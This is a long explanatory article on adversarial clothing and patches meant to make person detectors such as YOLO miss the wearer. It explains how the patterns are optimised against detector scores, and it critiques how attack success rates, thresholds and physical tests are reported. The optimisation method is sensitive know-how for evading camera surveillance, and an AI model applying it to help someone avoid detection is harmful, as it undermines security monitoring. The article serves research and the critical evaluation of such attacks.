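# Testing adversarial clothing against YOLO and other object detectors in real-life conditions

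## What does an adversarial garment do to a detector such as YOLO?

Adversarial clothing carries a printed or knitted pattern designed to make an object detector miss the wearer. An object detector is a computer-vision model that draws boxes around the things in an image and labels each box, for example "person" or "car". Surveillance systems, robots and self-driving cars use these models. A program optimises the pattern by adjusting the colours of an image over many rounds until a chosen detector gives low scores to people who carry that image. The result is usually a busy, multicoloured print, though some later designs resemble camouflage.

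Many of the published tests use YOLO, a family of fast detectors that began with Redmon, Divvala and colleagues' *You Only Look Once* (2015). In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call it the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry, but they work for Ultralytics, which develops several of the most used versions.

An effective garment lowers the score of every box the detector proposes around the wearer, until no score is high enough for the software to report a detection. How hard this is depends on the steps between the camera frame and the final box.

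### From camera frame to "person" box

The software first scales each frame to a working size, by default 640 pixels in the current Ultralytics package. A single neural network then processes the whole frame in one pass. Ultralytics' *YOLO Architecture Explained* divides the network into three parts. The backbone extracts visual features at several resolutions, the neck combines the coarse and fine features, and the head uses them to predict boxes and scores.

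The head proposes far more boxes than there are objects. Ultralytics' *Detection Head* gives the figures for a 640 × 640 pixel image. The head lays grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells over the image and proposes one box per cell, or 8,400 in total. Each box has 80 class scores, one for each kind of object, including "person", in COCO, the public image collection on which developers commonly train these models. The finer grids are for smaller objects, so somebody walking towards the camera moves from finer to coarser grids, and a pattern has to keep the "person" score low on all of them.

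The software then discards every candidate box whose confidence score, a number between 0 and 1, is below the detection threshold. Ultralytics sets this threshold at 0.25 by default. Several boxes usually remain around the same person, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the box with the highest score and deletes the others that overlap it too much. NMS measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch, and the default limit is 0.5. The remaining boxes, at most 300 per image by default, are the detector's output, which an alarm or a people counter then uses.

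Duplicate removal (non-maximum suppression, or NMS) makes the attacker's job harder. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim et al., 2019) explains that hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes can overlap one person. If a pattern suppresses only the best of them, NMS selects the next best and the person still gets a box. The pattern has to push all of them under the confidence threshold at once, whereas an attack on an image classifier only has to change one label for the whole picture. Whether the attack succeeds also depends on where the threshold is set. Suppose the wearer's best box scores 0.85 in a plain shirt and 0.30 in a patterned one. The detector still reports a person in the patterned shirt at a threshold of 0.25, but not at 0.4.

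Many garment tests also include Faster R-CNN, an older detector that works in two stages. The first stage proposes regions and scores each on whether it contains any object, and the second classifies the regions that score well. A pattern can hide the wearer at either stage, by keeping the region from being passed on or by making its contents look like background.

### Where YOLO versions differ

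The name YOLO covers models whose heads produce different numbers, and a pattern has to target a number that exists. In the 2015 model, Redmon and colleagues used a grid of 7 × 7 cells with two boxes per cell, 98 boxes in all. Each box had a confidence score, which they defined as the probability that the box contains an object multiplied by the IoU between the predicted box and the true one. Each cell also had class probabilities on the assumption that an object was present. The final score for "person" was the product:

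Pr(person | object) × Pr(object) × IoU = Pr(person) × IoU

An adversarial pattern can target either of two scores in YOLO. One, which later work calls the objectness score, reflects whether an object is present, and the other reflects what the object is. YOLO multiplies them, so a pattern that drives either score close to zero removes the box.

Newer YOLO versions no longer have a separate objectness score. According to *TACO* (2024), a study of adversarial patterns for trucks, YOLOv8's developers found the score redundant, so the head now outputs class scores directly.

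| Version | Separate objectness score | Removal of duplicate boxes |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 to YOLOv5 (original designs) | Yes | NMS |
| YOLOv7 | Yes | NMS |
| YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLO11 | No | NMS |
| YOLOv10 | No | Not needed |
| YOLO26 | No | NMS by default, optional |

Two tests reported as using YOLOv5 may have used detectors with different outputs. Ultralytics now distributes a "YOLOv5u" that combines the YOLOv5 design with YOLOv8's head, which outputs no objectness score.

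The last column of the table reflects a second change. *YOLOv10* (2024) describes training a detector with two heads, one that learns to propose several boxes per object and one that learns to propose exactly one. The finished detector uses the second head, so there are no duplicates to remove. YOLO26, which Ultralytics released in January 2026, also has two heads. Jocher and colleagues present the version without NMS as its native mode, but according to the company's current documentation, the software uses the other head, with NMS, by default. The next generation, YOLO27, will differ more. Sapkota and Karkee (2025), in *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, a review they revised in September 2026, describe a preview whose larger models use a transformer decoder, which outputs a set of objects directly. Ultralytics had not released YOLO27 by the start of December 2026.

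In *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024) computed patches against 28 detectors and minimised different scores for different YOLO versions. For YOLOv7 they minimised the highest objectness score in the image. For YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 they had to minimise the highest class score, and for YOLOv10 the sum of the highest scores from its two heads. YOLOv8 has no objectness score, so a 2019 pattern designed to lower that score in YOLOv2 no longer has its original target. The pattern may still lower YOLOv8's class score, since both scores depend on the same kind of visual features, but its design does not guarantee this.

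### How designers compute a pattern

Developers train a detector by showing it images and adjusting its internal weights until it finds the people in them. To compute an adversarial pattern, researchers use the same process but keep the weights fixed and change the pixels of the pattern instead. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Simen Thys, Wiebe Van Ranst and Toon Goedemé of KU Leuven in Belgium applied this method to people. They computed an adversarial patch, a square image for a person to hold in front of the body, against YOLOv2.

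1. They ran the detector over photographs of pedestrians from a public collection, the Inria dataset, and stored the boxes it drew around people.
2. They pasted the patch onto every person, at a fixed position relative to the box. The patch started as random noise. Before each pasting the program rotated it by up to 20 degrees either way, rescaled it, added noise and varied its brightness and contrast.
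3. They ran the detector on the altered photographs and read off the scores.
4. They computed the gradient, which gives, for each pixel of the patch, how the score would change if that pixel's colour changed slightly. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, obtains it for all pixels by working backwards from the score through the network's layers.
5. The program shifted every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the score, and the loop started again with other photographs.

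The random changes in the second step simulate the variation that a real camera and a real hand introduce. Without them, the loop could produce a patch that works only at one exact angle and brightness. This method needs the detector's weights because the program uses them to calculate the gradient in the fourth step.

The quantity that the loop drives down is the loss. Thys and colleagues built theirs from three terms:

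L = α·Lnps + β·Ltv + Lobj

Lobj, the detection term, is the highest objectness score anywhere in the image. Lnps, the non-printability score, sums the distance between each pixel's colour and the nearest colour in a set that a common printer can produce. Ltv, the total variation, measures roughness by summing √((p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))²) over the patch, where p(i+1,j) and p(i,j+1) are the neighbours below and to the side of pixel p(i,j). It is small when neighbouring pixels have similar colours, so it favours smooth transitions over fine speckle, which a camera some metres away would blur anyway. The factors α and β, which the researchers chose by trial, set the weights of Lnps and Ltv. Only Lobj attacks the detector, while the other two terms restrict the patch to colours and patterns that can survive printing and filming, which presumably makes it weaker on the screen.

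Other designers have kept the loop but changed the detection term. Because Lobj uses the maximum score, each round targets only one candidate box per image, and when that box's score falls, another becomes the highest. Wu and colleagues instead summed a penalty over all candidates. For a raw score s, where a positive value means "person", the penalty is max(s + 1, 0)². Candidates already below −1 add nothing, so optimization does not use the patch's limited area on boxes the detector would discard anyway.

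*Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) distinguishes attacks that make the detector label a person as something else from attacks that make the box vanish, and chooses the second. Thys and colleagues tried lowering the objectness score, the class score for "person", and the product of the two. Lowering the class score tended to switch the label to a different object. One patch from the product version resembled a teddy bear, one of COCO's 80 classes. They saw this as a weakness, since such a patch is less likely to work on a detector whose training data contain no teddy bears.

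### The carried patch of 2019

Thys and colleagues tested their patches by pasting them into the Inria test photographs and measuring the share of people that YOLOv2 still found at a threshold of 0.4. Without a patch, the share was 100%. A control patch of random noise lowered it to 87.14%. The patch that targeted the class score lowered it to 77.58%, the one that targeted the product of the class score and objectness to 39.31%, and the one that targeted objectness alone to 26.46%.

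The 100% is true by construction because the reference boxes came from running the same detector on the same photographs before patching. People whom YOLOv2 missed at that stage were never counted. The noise patch is a more informative baseline because it shows the effect of simply covering the middle of the body, which lowered the detection rate by about 13 percentage points. The best patch lowered it by a further 61. The class-score patch lowered it by less than ten points more than random noise did, so the difference between a strong patch and a weak one came mostly from which score the patch was trained to lower.

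These figures are for patches pasted into images. The researchers also printed the patch at roughly 40 by 40 centimetres and filmed someone carrying it in front of their body. They published stills and a video and judged that it worked "quite well", but they gave no success rate, a gap that Wu and colleagues pointed out the same year. They observed that the carrier had to hold the patch in the right place. Most failures in the pasted tests also occurred when the patch was away from the centre of the person, which is unsurprising because the loop had only ever placed it at the centre. For cameras, the 2019 work therefore demonstrates only that the effect can survive printing, on a detector that is now many versions old.

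Its conclusion proposed using a clothing simulation to compute a T-shirt print as the next step. Unlike a stiff board, cloth folds and wraps around the body, and later designers put much of their effort into simulating this. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of loop on a three-dimensional model of a clothed person. Software rendered the figure from various angles against 376 training backgrounds, the detector scored the images, and the gradient guided changes to the texture of the virtual clothes. The team then printed the texture on fabric and had it tailored into a shirt and trousers.

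### What the garment leaves untouched

When a detector draws no box around the wearer, the camera still films them, and a guard at a monitor still sees a person in a conspicuous shirt. But the system may not trigger its automatic responses, such as an alarm. Thys and colleagues framed their result this way, as the share of alarms that a patch would circumvent. If the owner has set the system to store video only after a detection, a miss could also mean that no recording exists.

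Face recognition is a different task from person detection and uses a different model. It establishes who someone is by comparing their face with stored ones, whereas a person detector only registers that somebody is there. Attacks on face recognition have been studied separately, and Thys and colleagues cite printed eyeglass frames as an early example. The patterns of Wu and colleagues left the wearer's face, hands and legs uncovered. A shirt optimised against "person" scores is not designed to affect a face recogniser, but it could do so indirectly in a system that searches for faces only inside the boxes of a person detector.

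A tracker links boxes from successive frames into one person's path, and it usually gets those boxes from the detector. If a garment suppressed the box in every frame, the tracker would have nothing to link. If it worked in half the frames, it would leave gaps, and many trackers can bridge short gaps. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that the same object can have very different consequences depending on whether a system detects, links detections over time or combines visible with infrared images. An infrared camera may hardly register a pattern of printed colours.

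### Kinds of attack and kinds of test

Research on these attacks often distinguishes them by how much the pattern's maker knows about the detector. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) defines a white-box attack as one in which the maker has full access to the model, including the weights needed to compute the gradient. In a black-box attack, the maker has no such access. The maker can instead compute the pattern on another detector and hope that it also works on the target, build a surrogate model that imitates the target, or query the target repeatedly and learn from its outputs. Wu and colleagues consider full access the exception in realistic situations. Somebody walking past a camera rarely knows which detector it uses.

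The second distinction is between digital and physical tests. In a digital test, software pastes or renders the pattern into images. Such a test is inexpensive and repeatable, and it can cover thousands of pictures under identical conditions. In a physical test, a camera films the printed pattern, usually in a place the testers chose. Zhang and colleagues, for example, filmed two people turning in circles in the team's adversarial clothes and took evenly spaced frames from the video.

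A field test is a physical test in an uncontrolled place or on a camera system in actual use. *Safety in Embodied AI* sorts attacks only into digital and physical, and researchers often write "physical world" or "real world" for any test that involves a printed pattern and a camera. Those terms can describe a test in a quiet courtyard with the researchers' own copy of the detector running on a laptop. Whether a test is physical is independent of whether it is white-box. The video by Thys and colleagues shows a white-box physical test, because the board and camera were real and the researchers had used the detector's weights to compute the patch.

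## How is success counted, and why can one garment score both 20% and 80%?

Most garment tests report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test frames in which the detector misses the wearer. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, compute it as

ASR = undetected persons / annotated persons

An annotated person is someone the testers have drawn a reference box around by hand. The testers count that person as undetected unless the detector draws a box that meets a minimum confidence score and overlaps the reference box by a minimum amount, measured as intersection over union (IoU). Zhu and colleagues chose a minimum score of 0.7 and an IoU above 0.5. Other teams chose other values, and changing either one can move the result by tens of percentage points, even with the same garment, footage and detector.

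### The detection threshold

Suppose a camera films someone in a patterned shirt for ten frames, and the detector's most confident "person" box in each frame scores 0.82, 0.71, 0.64, 0.55, 0.48, 0.41, 0.33, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.15. With the detection threshold at 0.7, the detector reports the wearer in two frames and misses them in eight, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 80%. At 0.5 it misses them in six, so the ASR is 60%. At 0.25 it misses them in two, so the same shirt scores 20%.

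Real tests and software use all three of these thresholds, and the higher ones favour the garment. Zhu and colleagues describe 0.6 or 0.7 as the usual setting in attacks on pedestrian detection. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of camouflage against drones, used 0.5. The Ultralytics default is 0.25.

If testers set the threshold too low, the detector also draws false boxes on lamp posts and shadows. In the supplement to *Adversarial T-shirt*, Xu and colleagues plotted how often YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN found people in normal clothing and people in the adversarial T-shirt, at thresholds from 0.50 to 0.80. They chose 0.7, where both detectors still found more than 97% of the normally dressed people.

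This condition rules out the easiest way to inflate an ASR, which is to raise the threshold until the detector also misses people in plain shirts. But it only sets an upper limit on the threshold. A detector finds at least as many people at 0.5 as at 0.7, so 0.5 would also have met the 97% condition, and the T-shirt's ASR would have been the same or lower. Justifying 0.7 over 0.5 would require the number of false alarms at each threshold, which the supplement does not give.

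Zhu and colleagues ran this analysis in simulation over a wider range of thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9. The ASR rose with the threshold, but the adversarial pattern scored clearly higher than a random pattern and ordinary clothing at every threshold. The ranking of the garments therefore depended much less on the threshold than the percentages did.

### Recall, average precision and box overlap

Recall is the share of annotated people that the detector finds. If the rules for a correct box are the same, ASR is 1 minus recall. Thys and colleagues reported that their best pasted patch lowered recall to 26.46%, which corresponds to an ASR of 73.54%. Recall doesn't count false boxes, so a detector that put a "person" box on everything in the street would have perfect recall. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, so false boxes lower it.

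Wu and colleagues used both quantities to set their thresholds. The same threshold can be strict for one detector and lenient for another, since networks differ in how high they score an obvious pedestrian. For each detector other than YOLOv2, they therefore picked the threshold with the best F1 score on ordinary COCO photographs:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each of these detectors then worked at its own best balance between missed people and false boxes, so comparing them is fairer than it would be with one fixed number for all of them.

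Average precision (AP) doesn't use a single threshold. It averages precision over all levels of recall as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. Wu and colleagues reported it alongside their success rates. AP is useful for comparing detectors but can mislead about garments, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a pattern lowers every person's score from 0.9 to 0.3, and no false box scores above 0.2. Every person still ranks ahead of every false box, so AP remains at 100%, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses everyone. Conversely, a pattern that makes the detector draw extra boxes on the background lowers AP without hiding the wearer.

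The overlap rule matters when the detector draws a box but places it badly. Wu and colleagues recorded a success when there was no box on the wearer, a partial success when a box covered less than half of the person, and a failure when the detector found the person properly. Most later tests have only two categories, so a badly placed box counts as a success or a failure depending on the IoU limit.

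Yan and colleagues measured the effect of the IoU threshold in a digital test on Faster R-CNN. They rendered the repeating print from *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) onto moving figures and kept the confidence threshold at 0.5. The print's ASR was 8.12% when a box needed an IoU of only 0.01 to count as a detection, 12.08% at 0.1, 37.22% at 0.3 and 62.20% at 0.5. So in roughly half of the cases, the detector found the person but drew a poor box. An intruder alarm would have gone off in those cases, so 8% is the better estimate of how often the print would defeat it. The 62% may be more relevant for a robot that has to steer around the person.

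The same print scored between 26% and 29% on YOLOv8 at all four limits. Some of those values fell slightly as the rule became stricter. On a fixed set of detections, a stricter rule can only add misses, so the four columns probably come from separate runs, and differences of a point or two between them are noise.

In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) sorted failures by what the model drew instead of a correct box. An omission is no box, a substitution is a box on the patch, and a displacement is a box on neither the patch nor the person. They pasted patches onto photographs and tested eleven models. Omissions made up 93% to 95% of the failures for YOLO11s and YOLO26s, small versions of two recent YOLO generations, but only about half for the larger of two Grounding DINO models, which find objects from a text description.

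They consider omissions the less dangerous kind of error, since a system that receives no box can detect that something went wrong. That is reasonable for a robot told to find a person known to be in the room, but not for a surveillance camera, where the output is the same whether the detector missed someone or the street was empty.

### Control garments

An ASR of 80% means little without knowing how often the detector would have missed the same person in other clothes. The thermal-clothing study by Zhu and colleagues has unusually clear controls. Because a thermal camera records heat rather than colour, the team fixed 36 squares of aerogel, an insulating material, inside a thin coat. Each square was 6 centimetres wide and appeared as a black patch in the thermal image. The team used a program to optimise the squares' positions and angles against a version of YOLOv9 that they had trained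 further on thermal street scenes.

They then recorded 100 videos with eight volunteers, half of them indoors and half outdoors. The volunteers turned on the spot at a steady speed, 3, 5 or 7 metres from a fixed camera. The same people wore the adversarial coat, a coat with 36 randomly placed squares, and ordinary clothing in the same positions. Taking three frames from each second of video gave 6,000 images, a third for each kind of clothing.

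| Clothing | ASR indoors | ASR outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Random squares | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Adversarial squares | 80.11% | 76.85% |
| *Adversarial minus ordinary* | *72.99 points* | *68.47 points* |
| *Adversarial minus random* | *53.58 points* | *53.82 points* |

The indoor figure of 80.11% has three parts. At this threshold, YOLOv9 missed 7 in 100 people even when they wore no insulating squares. Wearing the squares in any arrangement added about 19 points. The computed arrangement added the remaining 54 points, which are the effect of the adversarial design.

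Subtraction also changes how to interpret the outdoor result. The ASR was about three points lower outdoors, which the researchers suggest is because the outdoor environment is more complex. In hot weather, for example, the squares approach body temperature and fade from the image. But the advantage over random squares was almost the same indoors and outdoors, while the effect of wearing squares at all fell from 19 points to 15. With eight volunteers, differences this small could also be due to chance.

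All of these results are against the detector the team had computed the pattern for, at a threshold of 0.7, and are averages over a particular mix of poses and distances. In separate tests, the coat scored 81.06% on volunteers standing with their arms hanging, 60.79% when they crossed their arms over the pattern, and 56.19% when they sat with their arms crossed over it. The success rate fell quickly beyond 8 metres. A test with more crossed arms or longer distances would therefore have produced a lower average for the same coat.

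### Separating the pattern from mere covering

Covering part of the body can lower detection by itself, as Thys and colleagues' random-noise patch did. Testing a plain garment of the same cut shows how much of the effect comes from coverage alone. The security researcher Bill Swearingen's noRecognition project compares every pattern with a solid black garment that covers exactly the same area, according to hamradio.my's article *DarkCogswell*. If the detector misses the wearer 10% of the time in black and 65% of the time in the pattern, the pattern gets credit for 55 percentage points.

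Wu and colleagues used a grey patch for the same purpose in their digital tests. The nearest equivalent in the thermal study is a coat that insulates everywhere. Zhu and colleagues cite their earlier finding that such clothing had only a weak effect. Their simulations partly support this. The ASR rose from 22.38% with six squares to 86.38% with 36, then fell to 83.73% with 60, whereas it should have kept rising if covering the body were the main cause.

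A black control garment cannot show whether any busy print would have worked as well as the computed one. Testing that requires a random print of similar colours and coarseness. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, designed adversarial clothes that resemble military camouflage, and used random colours and random camouflage as controls. The camouflage control matters because ordinary camouflage can work against detectors without optimisation. Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025), in *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, inserted a person in conventional camouflage into photographs of Dutch dunes and of Amsterdam. YOLOv4-tiny, a small YOLO version, missed some of these figures, and its confidence in the others depended on the background and on where they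 stood.

Subtraction has a weakness of its own when the control is already hard to detect. If the detector misses 70 of 100 people behind a grey square and all 100 behind the adversarial one, subtraction credits the pattern with 30 points, although it hid everybody whom the grey square had left visible. Liang and colleagues therefore propose a conditional attack success rate:

cASR = (1/|G|) · Σ fᵢ, summed over the images i in G

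G is the set of images in which the model still finds the person behind a grey square, and |G| is the number of images in that set. For each of these images, fᵢ is 1 if the model misses the person when the adversarial patch replaces the grey square, and 0 otherwise. In the example, G contains 30 images and the model misses the person in all of them when the adversarial patch is used, so the cASR is 100%.

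The researchers also noticed that the grey square impairs detection most in models that draw precise boxes. When something covers the middle of the body, a tight box loses much of its overlap, while a loose box still passes the IoU limit. Raw ASR would therefore overstate the attack's success against precise models.

The cASR needs the same image twice, once with each patch. Software can produce such pairs easily, and Liang and colleagues did all their tests digitally. This is much harder with real clothes, because nobody can change shirts and repeat a walk with the same steps and folds. In physical tests, subtracting the rate for a control garment is usually the best researchers can do. The same people should wear both garments in the same positions, as the volunteers in the thermal study did.

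### From single frames to a person walking past

A surveillance camera records many frames of each passer-by, and one detection may be enough to trigger an alarm. Suppose a garment has an ASR of 80% and the detector's success in each frame is independent of the others. The chance that it misses the wearer in 30 frames running, about one second of video, is

0.8³⁰ ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.1%

The garment would need an ASR of about 97.7% to have an even chance of going undetected for that second. If the system instead raises an alarm only after five detections in a row, an 80% ASR keeps the chance of an alarm during those 30 frames below 1%, again assuming that frames are independent. An 80% ASR is therefore very effective against this system, though nearly useless against the first.

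Real frames, however, are not independent. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same pose, cloth folds and lighting, so if the detector misses the wearer in one, it will probably miss them in the next. Someone who crosses their arms over the pattern usually keeps them crossed for many frames.

The same frame-based ASR can mean that most people pass unnoticed or that nobody does, depending on how the misses cluster. Suppose ten people in the same adversarial shirt each walk past a camera for 30 frames. If the detector misses eight of them in every frame and detects the other two in every frame, the ASR is 80% and eight people pass unnoticed. If it instead detects all ten, but only in the six frames when each turns side-on, the ASR is still 80% and nobody passes unnoticed. If every frame had an independent 80% chance of a miss, about one walker in a thousand would pass unnoticed.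 The share of complete walks without a single detection would distinguish these cases, as would the longest unbroken run of detections.

### Why people, places and cameras count for more than frames

Counting frames also makes a test look larger than it is, because frames from the same video are not independent. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, three people turned slowly in front of a camera, normally 2 metres away, once in a laboratory and once on a brick walkway. For each garment, the researchers took 32 frames from each of six videos, or 192 frames in total.

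Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the number of independent observations to which such a sample corresponds:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per video, and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same video, from 0 for unrelated frames to 1 for identical results. The study did not measure ρ. If ρ were 0.5, the 192 frames would carry as much information as about 12 independent ones, and the margin of error around an ASR of 80% would be roughly 23 points either way, instead of 6 with 192 independent frames. Filming the same six scenes for longer would hardly reduce this margin, because the new frames would resemble those already in the sample.

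Even this calculation only covers people and places like those in the videos. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) reviewed seven studies that had tested adversarial hats, glasses, patches or clothing on people. Wu and colleagues had one participant, Xu and colleagues had five, and the largest study had ten. The number for Thys and colleagues was unknown. The reviewers asked for details and learned that researchers had often tested on themselves, friends or colleagues. The clothing tests rarely varied the wearers' height and weight or the way they wore the garment, so nobody could tell whether these mattered.

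The wearer's build and height probably affect the results, because a print stretches over a large body and hangs in folds on a slight one, and a short person's shirt appears at a different angle to a camera on a pole. Later studies have only partly tested this. The three actors in the tests by Hu and colleagues were all between 175 and 178 centimetres tall. Zhu and colleagues had eight volunteers, more than most studies, but computed their pattern on a single virtual person 1.75 metres tall.

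Tests should vary the camera as well, since each model has its own lens, colour processing and compression. In some additional tests, Xu and colleagues filmed five people with two cameras and averaged the results, but the cameras were successive iPhone models. Their main physical test used 928 frames from 24 videos shot in four settings. This is better evidence than 928 frames from one corridor, although the effective sample size is closer to 24 than to 928.

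### Weak spots without any pattern

Position alone can also make a detector miss a person in everyday clothes. In *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras*, Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2025) filmed a person standing still for one minute in each of 72 arrangements, combining three distances (2.5 to 10 metres), eight body angles and three camera heights (0.6 to 2.4 metres). They repeated this in a laboratory and outdoors in the morning, in the afternoon and at night, and averaged the score of the "person" boxes for each arrangement.

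Faster R-CNN's average confidence was 0.99 to 1.0 in daylight. It ranged from 0.55 to 1.0 at night and from 0.57 to 1.0 in the laboratory, dropping markedly when the person stood side-on to the camera. YOLOv3's confidence varied much more. In the laboratory, with the camera at 0.6 metres and the person 2.5 metres away, it was 0.89 from the front and 0.0 from either side, presumably because YOLOv3 drew no "person" box.

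With the camera at 1.8 metres and the person 10 metres away, YOLOv3's average confidence scores in the laboratory for the eight angles were 0.87, 0.36, 0.42, 0.72, 0.66, 0.46, 0.48 and 0.91. Five of the eight are below 0.7, so a tester who used that as the detection threshold could report an ASR of around 60% from this position for an adversarial shirt that had no effect. With a threshold of 0.25, all eight averages would count as detections. The true miss rates may be higher than these averages suggest, because the averages leave out frames in which the detector drew no box.

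The researchers also analysed 17 recordings, each about four hours long, from cameras over Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo, Broadway in New York and Castro Street in San Francisco. They ran five detectors on one frame every two seconds and mapped the average confidence for each part of the picture. All five detectors had areas of high and low confidence. At Shibuya Crossing, Faster R-CNN was less confident far from the camera and in a spot close to it where a pole partly hid passers-by.

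A pedestrian who enters an area where the detector often misses people stays there for several steps, so the detector may miss them for many consecutive frames whatever they are wearing. If testers compare someone wearing the adversarial shirt at the far end of a crossing with ordinary pedestrians near the camera, they measure the combined effect of distance and the shirt. To separate the two, someone in a control garment has to walk the same route under the same light.

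## What is lost between the screen and the street?

A printed pattern usually hides its wearer less well than the same pattern pasted into a photograph. The printer, lighting, air, lens, sensor and camera software all change the pattern before the detector receives it. *AdvScene* (2026) adds that the printed patch is fixed, so its effect also depends on the camera's path and the target's pose and distance. In 2019, Wu and colleagues tried to find the source of the loss by testing the same patterns in simulation, then on posters, then on sweatshirts.

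### From simulation to sweatshirts

The team computed patterns against YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two versions of Faster R-CNN, and pasted them onto people in COCO photographs. YOLOv2's average precision (AP) for people was 63.6% on the unaltered photographs, 48.0% with a grey patch on each person, and 10.7% with the pattern computed against it. The same pattern lowered the AP of one Faster R-CNN version from 82.2% to 21.5%.

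Next, the researchers printed ten patches as posters and photographed them at 15 places, from two distances and with the poster held at two heights. Including control photographs, they took 630 pictures. The adversarial posters still impaired the detectors more than the control posters did, but less than in the simulation. The Faster R-CNN version that had lost 61 points of AP in the simulation lost only a little against the printed posters. The YOLOv2 poster worked poorly upside down, which shows that the remaining effect came from the specific pattern and not from its busy look.

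Wu and colleagues considered three explanations for the loss. Pixelation and image compression might alter the pattern, the pasting software might leave artificial edges that help the pattern on the screen, or a large print might look different from the original file. They made "paper dolls" by printing 20 test photographs, laying small printed patches on the people in them, and photographing the result. The patches did only slightly better on the dolls than as posters, although the small prints were very accurate. They concluded that imaging, including pixelation, compression and the camera's processing, probably causes most of the loss.

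This makes the large print an unlikely cause, but it doesn't separate the other two explanations, because a paper patch laid on a paper photograph also lacks software-made edges. Printing the finished digital composite and photographing the print would keep those edges and add only the effects of the printer and the camera.

In the last stage, one person wore eight sweatshirt designs at ten places. The team photographed the front and back from two distances, taking 360 pictures including controls. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 patterns hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time. Each design appeared in only 40 pictures, so the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way even if the pictures were independent. Larger versions of the pattern worked better than smaller ones. When the detectors found the wearer, they often drew several fragmentary boxes, so the sweatshirts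 looked more effective when measured by AP than by success rate.

The 50% figure can't be compared with a digital one, because Wu and colleagues reported their simulation results only as AP. Later studies often have a similar problem. In *DAP*, Guesmi et al. (2024) reported success rates of up to 82.28% in digital tests with YOLOv7 and 65% in physical tests with YOLOv3-tiny running on smart cameras. The 17-point difference therefore reflects both the loss from printing and filming and the change of detector.

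### Ink and fabric

A printer can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, so the most saturated parts of a pattern come out duller. Thys and colleagues therefore penalised unprintable colours when they computed their patch. This penalty may not weaken the patch much on screen. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) compared the original patch with one computed without the penalty. YOLOv2's AP was 24.97% with the original patch and 44.60% with the unpenalised one, so the original was more effective. Each figure comes from a single, separately computed patch, so chance could account for part of the difference.

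Bagley and colleagues showed their patches on a flat screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, so they could switch patterns without reprinting or moving anything else. A tester could isolate the effect of ink by replacing the screen with a print of the same pattern in the same position and light. The method leaves out cloth, which has its own texture and folds as the wearer moves.

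Fabric can change the result even for the same detector. FCOS, one of the extra detectors Wu and colleagues tried, was the most vulnerable to the posters but quite robust to the sweatshirts. They suggest this is because sweatshirts look more like the clothing in its training photographs. A poster also hides the middle of the body in a way that a sweatshirt does not, so the two tests differ in more than material.

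### Light

The most systematic test of lighting is *Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024), from Graz University of Technology. The researchers used a printed patch rather than clothing, and placed it in an indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. The patch was designed to stop YOLOv3 from detecting anything in the scene, even objects it did not touch. They changed one condition at a time, then tried to reproduce each change in software. They measured the patch's effect by mean average precision (mAP), which is AP averaged over the kinds of object, so a lower value means a stronger patch.

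In the brightness test, the camera's exposure time stayed fixed while the room light varied from 4 to 61 lux. Dimming the light made little difference. When the light was bright enough to overexpose the image, the patch stopped working and mAP returned to its value without a patch. Overexposure turns different light colours into the same white, so the pattern loses its contrast. The digital patch worked equally well at every brightness. A camera with automatic exposure would overexpose less often, but a wearer in direct sun against a shaded background could still be overexposed.

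Coloured light had a similarly large effect. Under one coloured lamp, YOLOv3 scored a mAP of 0.4 with the patch present. When the researchers imitated the lamp in software as closely as they could, it scored 0.14. They describe this as a discrepancy of about 64%, which is the difference divided by the higher score. It is not the share of its effect that the patch lost, which would depend on the mAP without a patch under the same light. The physical patch failed under lamp colours from about 200 to 300 degrees on the colour wheel, roughly blue to magenta, while the digital patch showed only slight disturbances, and at different hues.

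One likely reason is that a digital hue shift moves all colours around the wheel together, so different colours remain different. But under a blue lamp, red ink has little red light to reflect and can become indistinguishable from black. Schack and colleagues also point out that the interaction of light with materials is hard to model, and that COCO contains few red or violet images.

Size and rotation also mattered, but their effects were similar in the room and on the screen. A patch 30% as wide as the image suppressed far more detections than one 12% as wide. The patch still worked when turned up to 40 degrees away from the camera, but tilting it sideways by more than 20 degrees cancelled its effect. Position mattered too, since in the digital tests the patch lost its effect on the tennis racket at a distance of about 400 pixels. Lighting therefore accounted for the largest differences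 between simulation and reality, while a simulation could predict the effects of geometry reasonably well. These results come from one indoor scene and patches on ordinary paper.

### The camera's own processing

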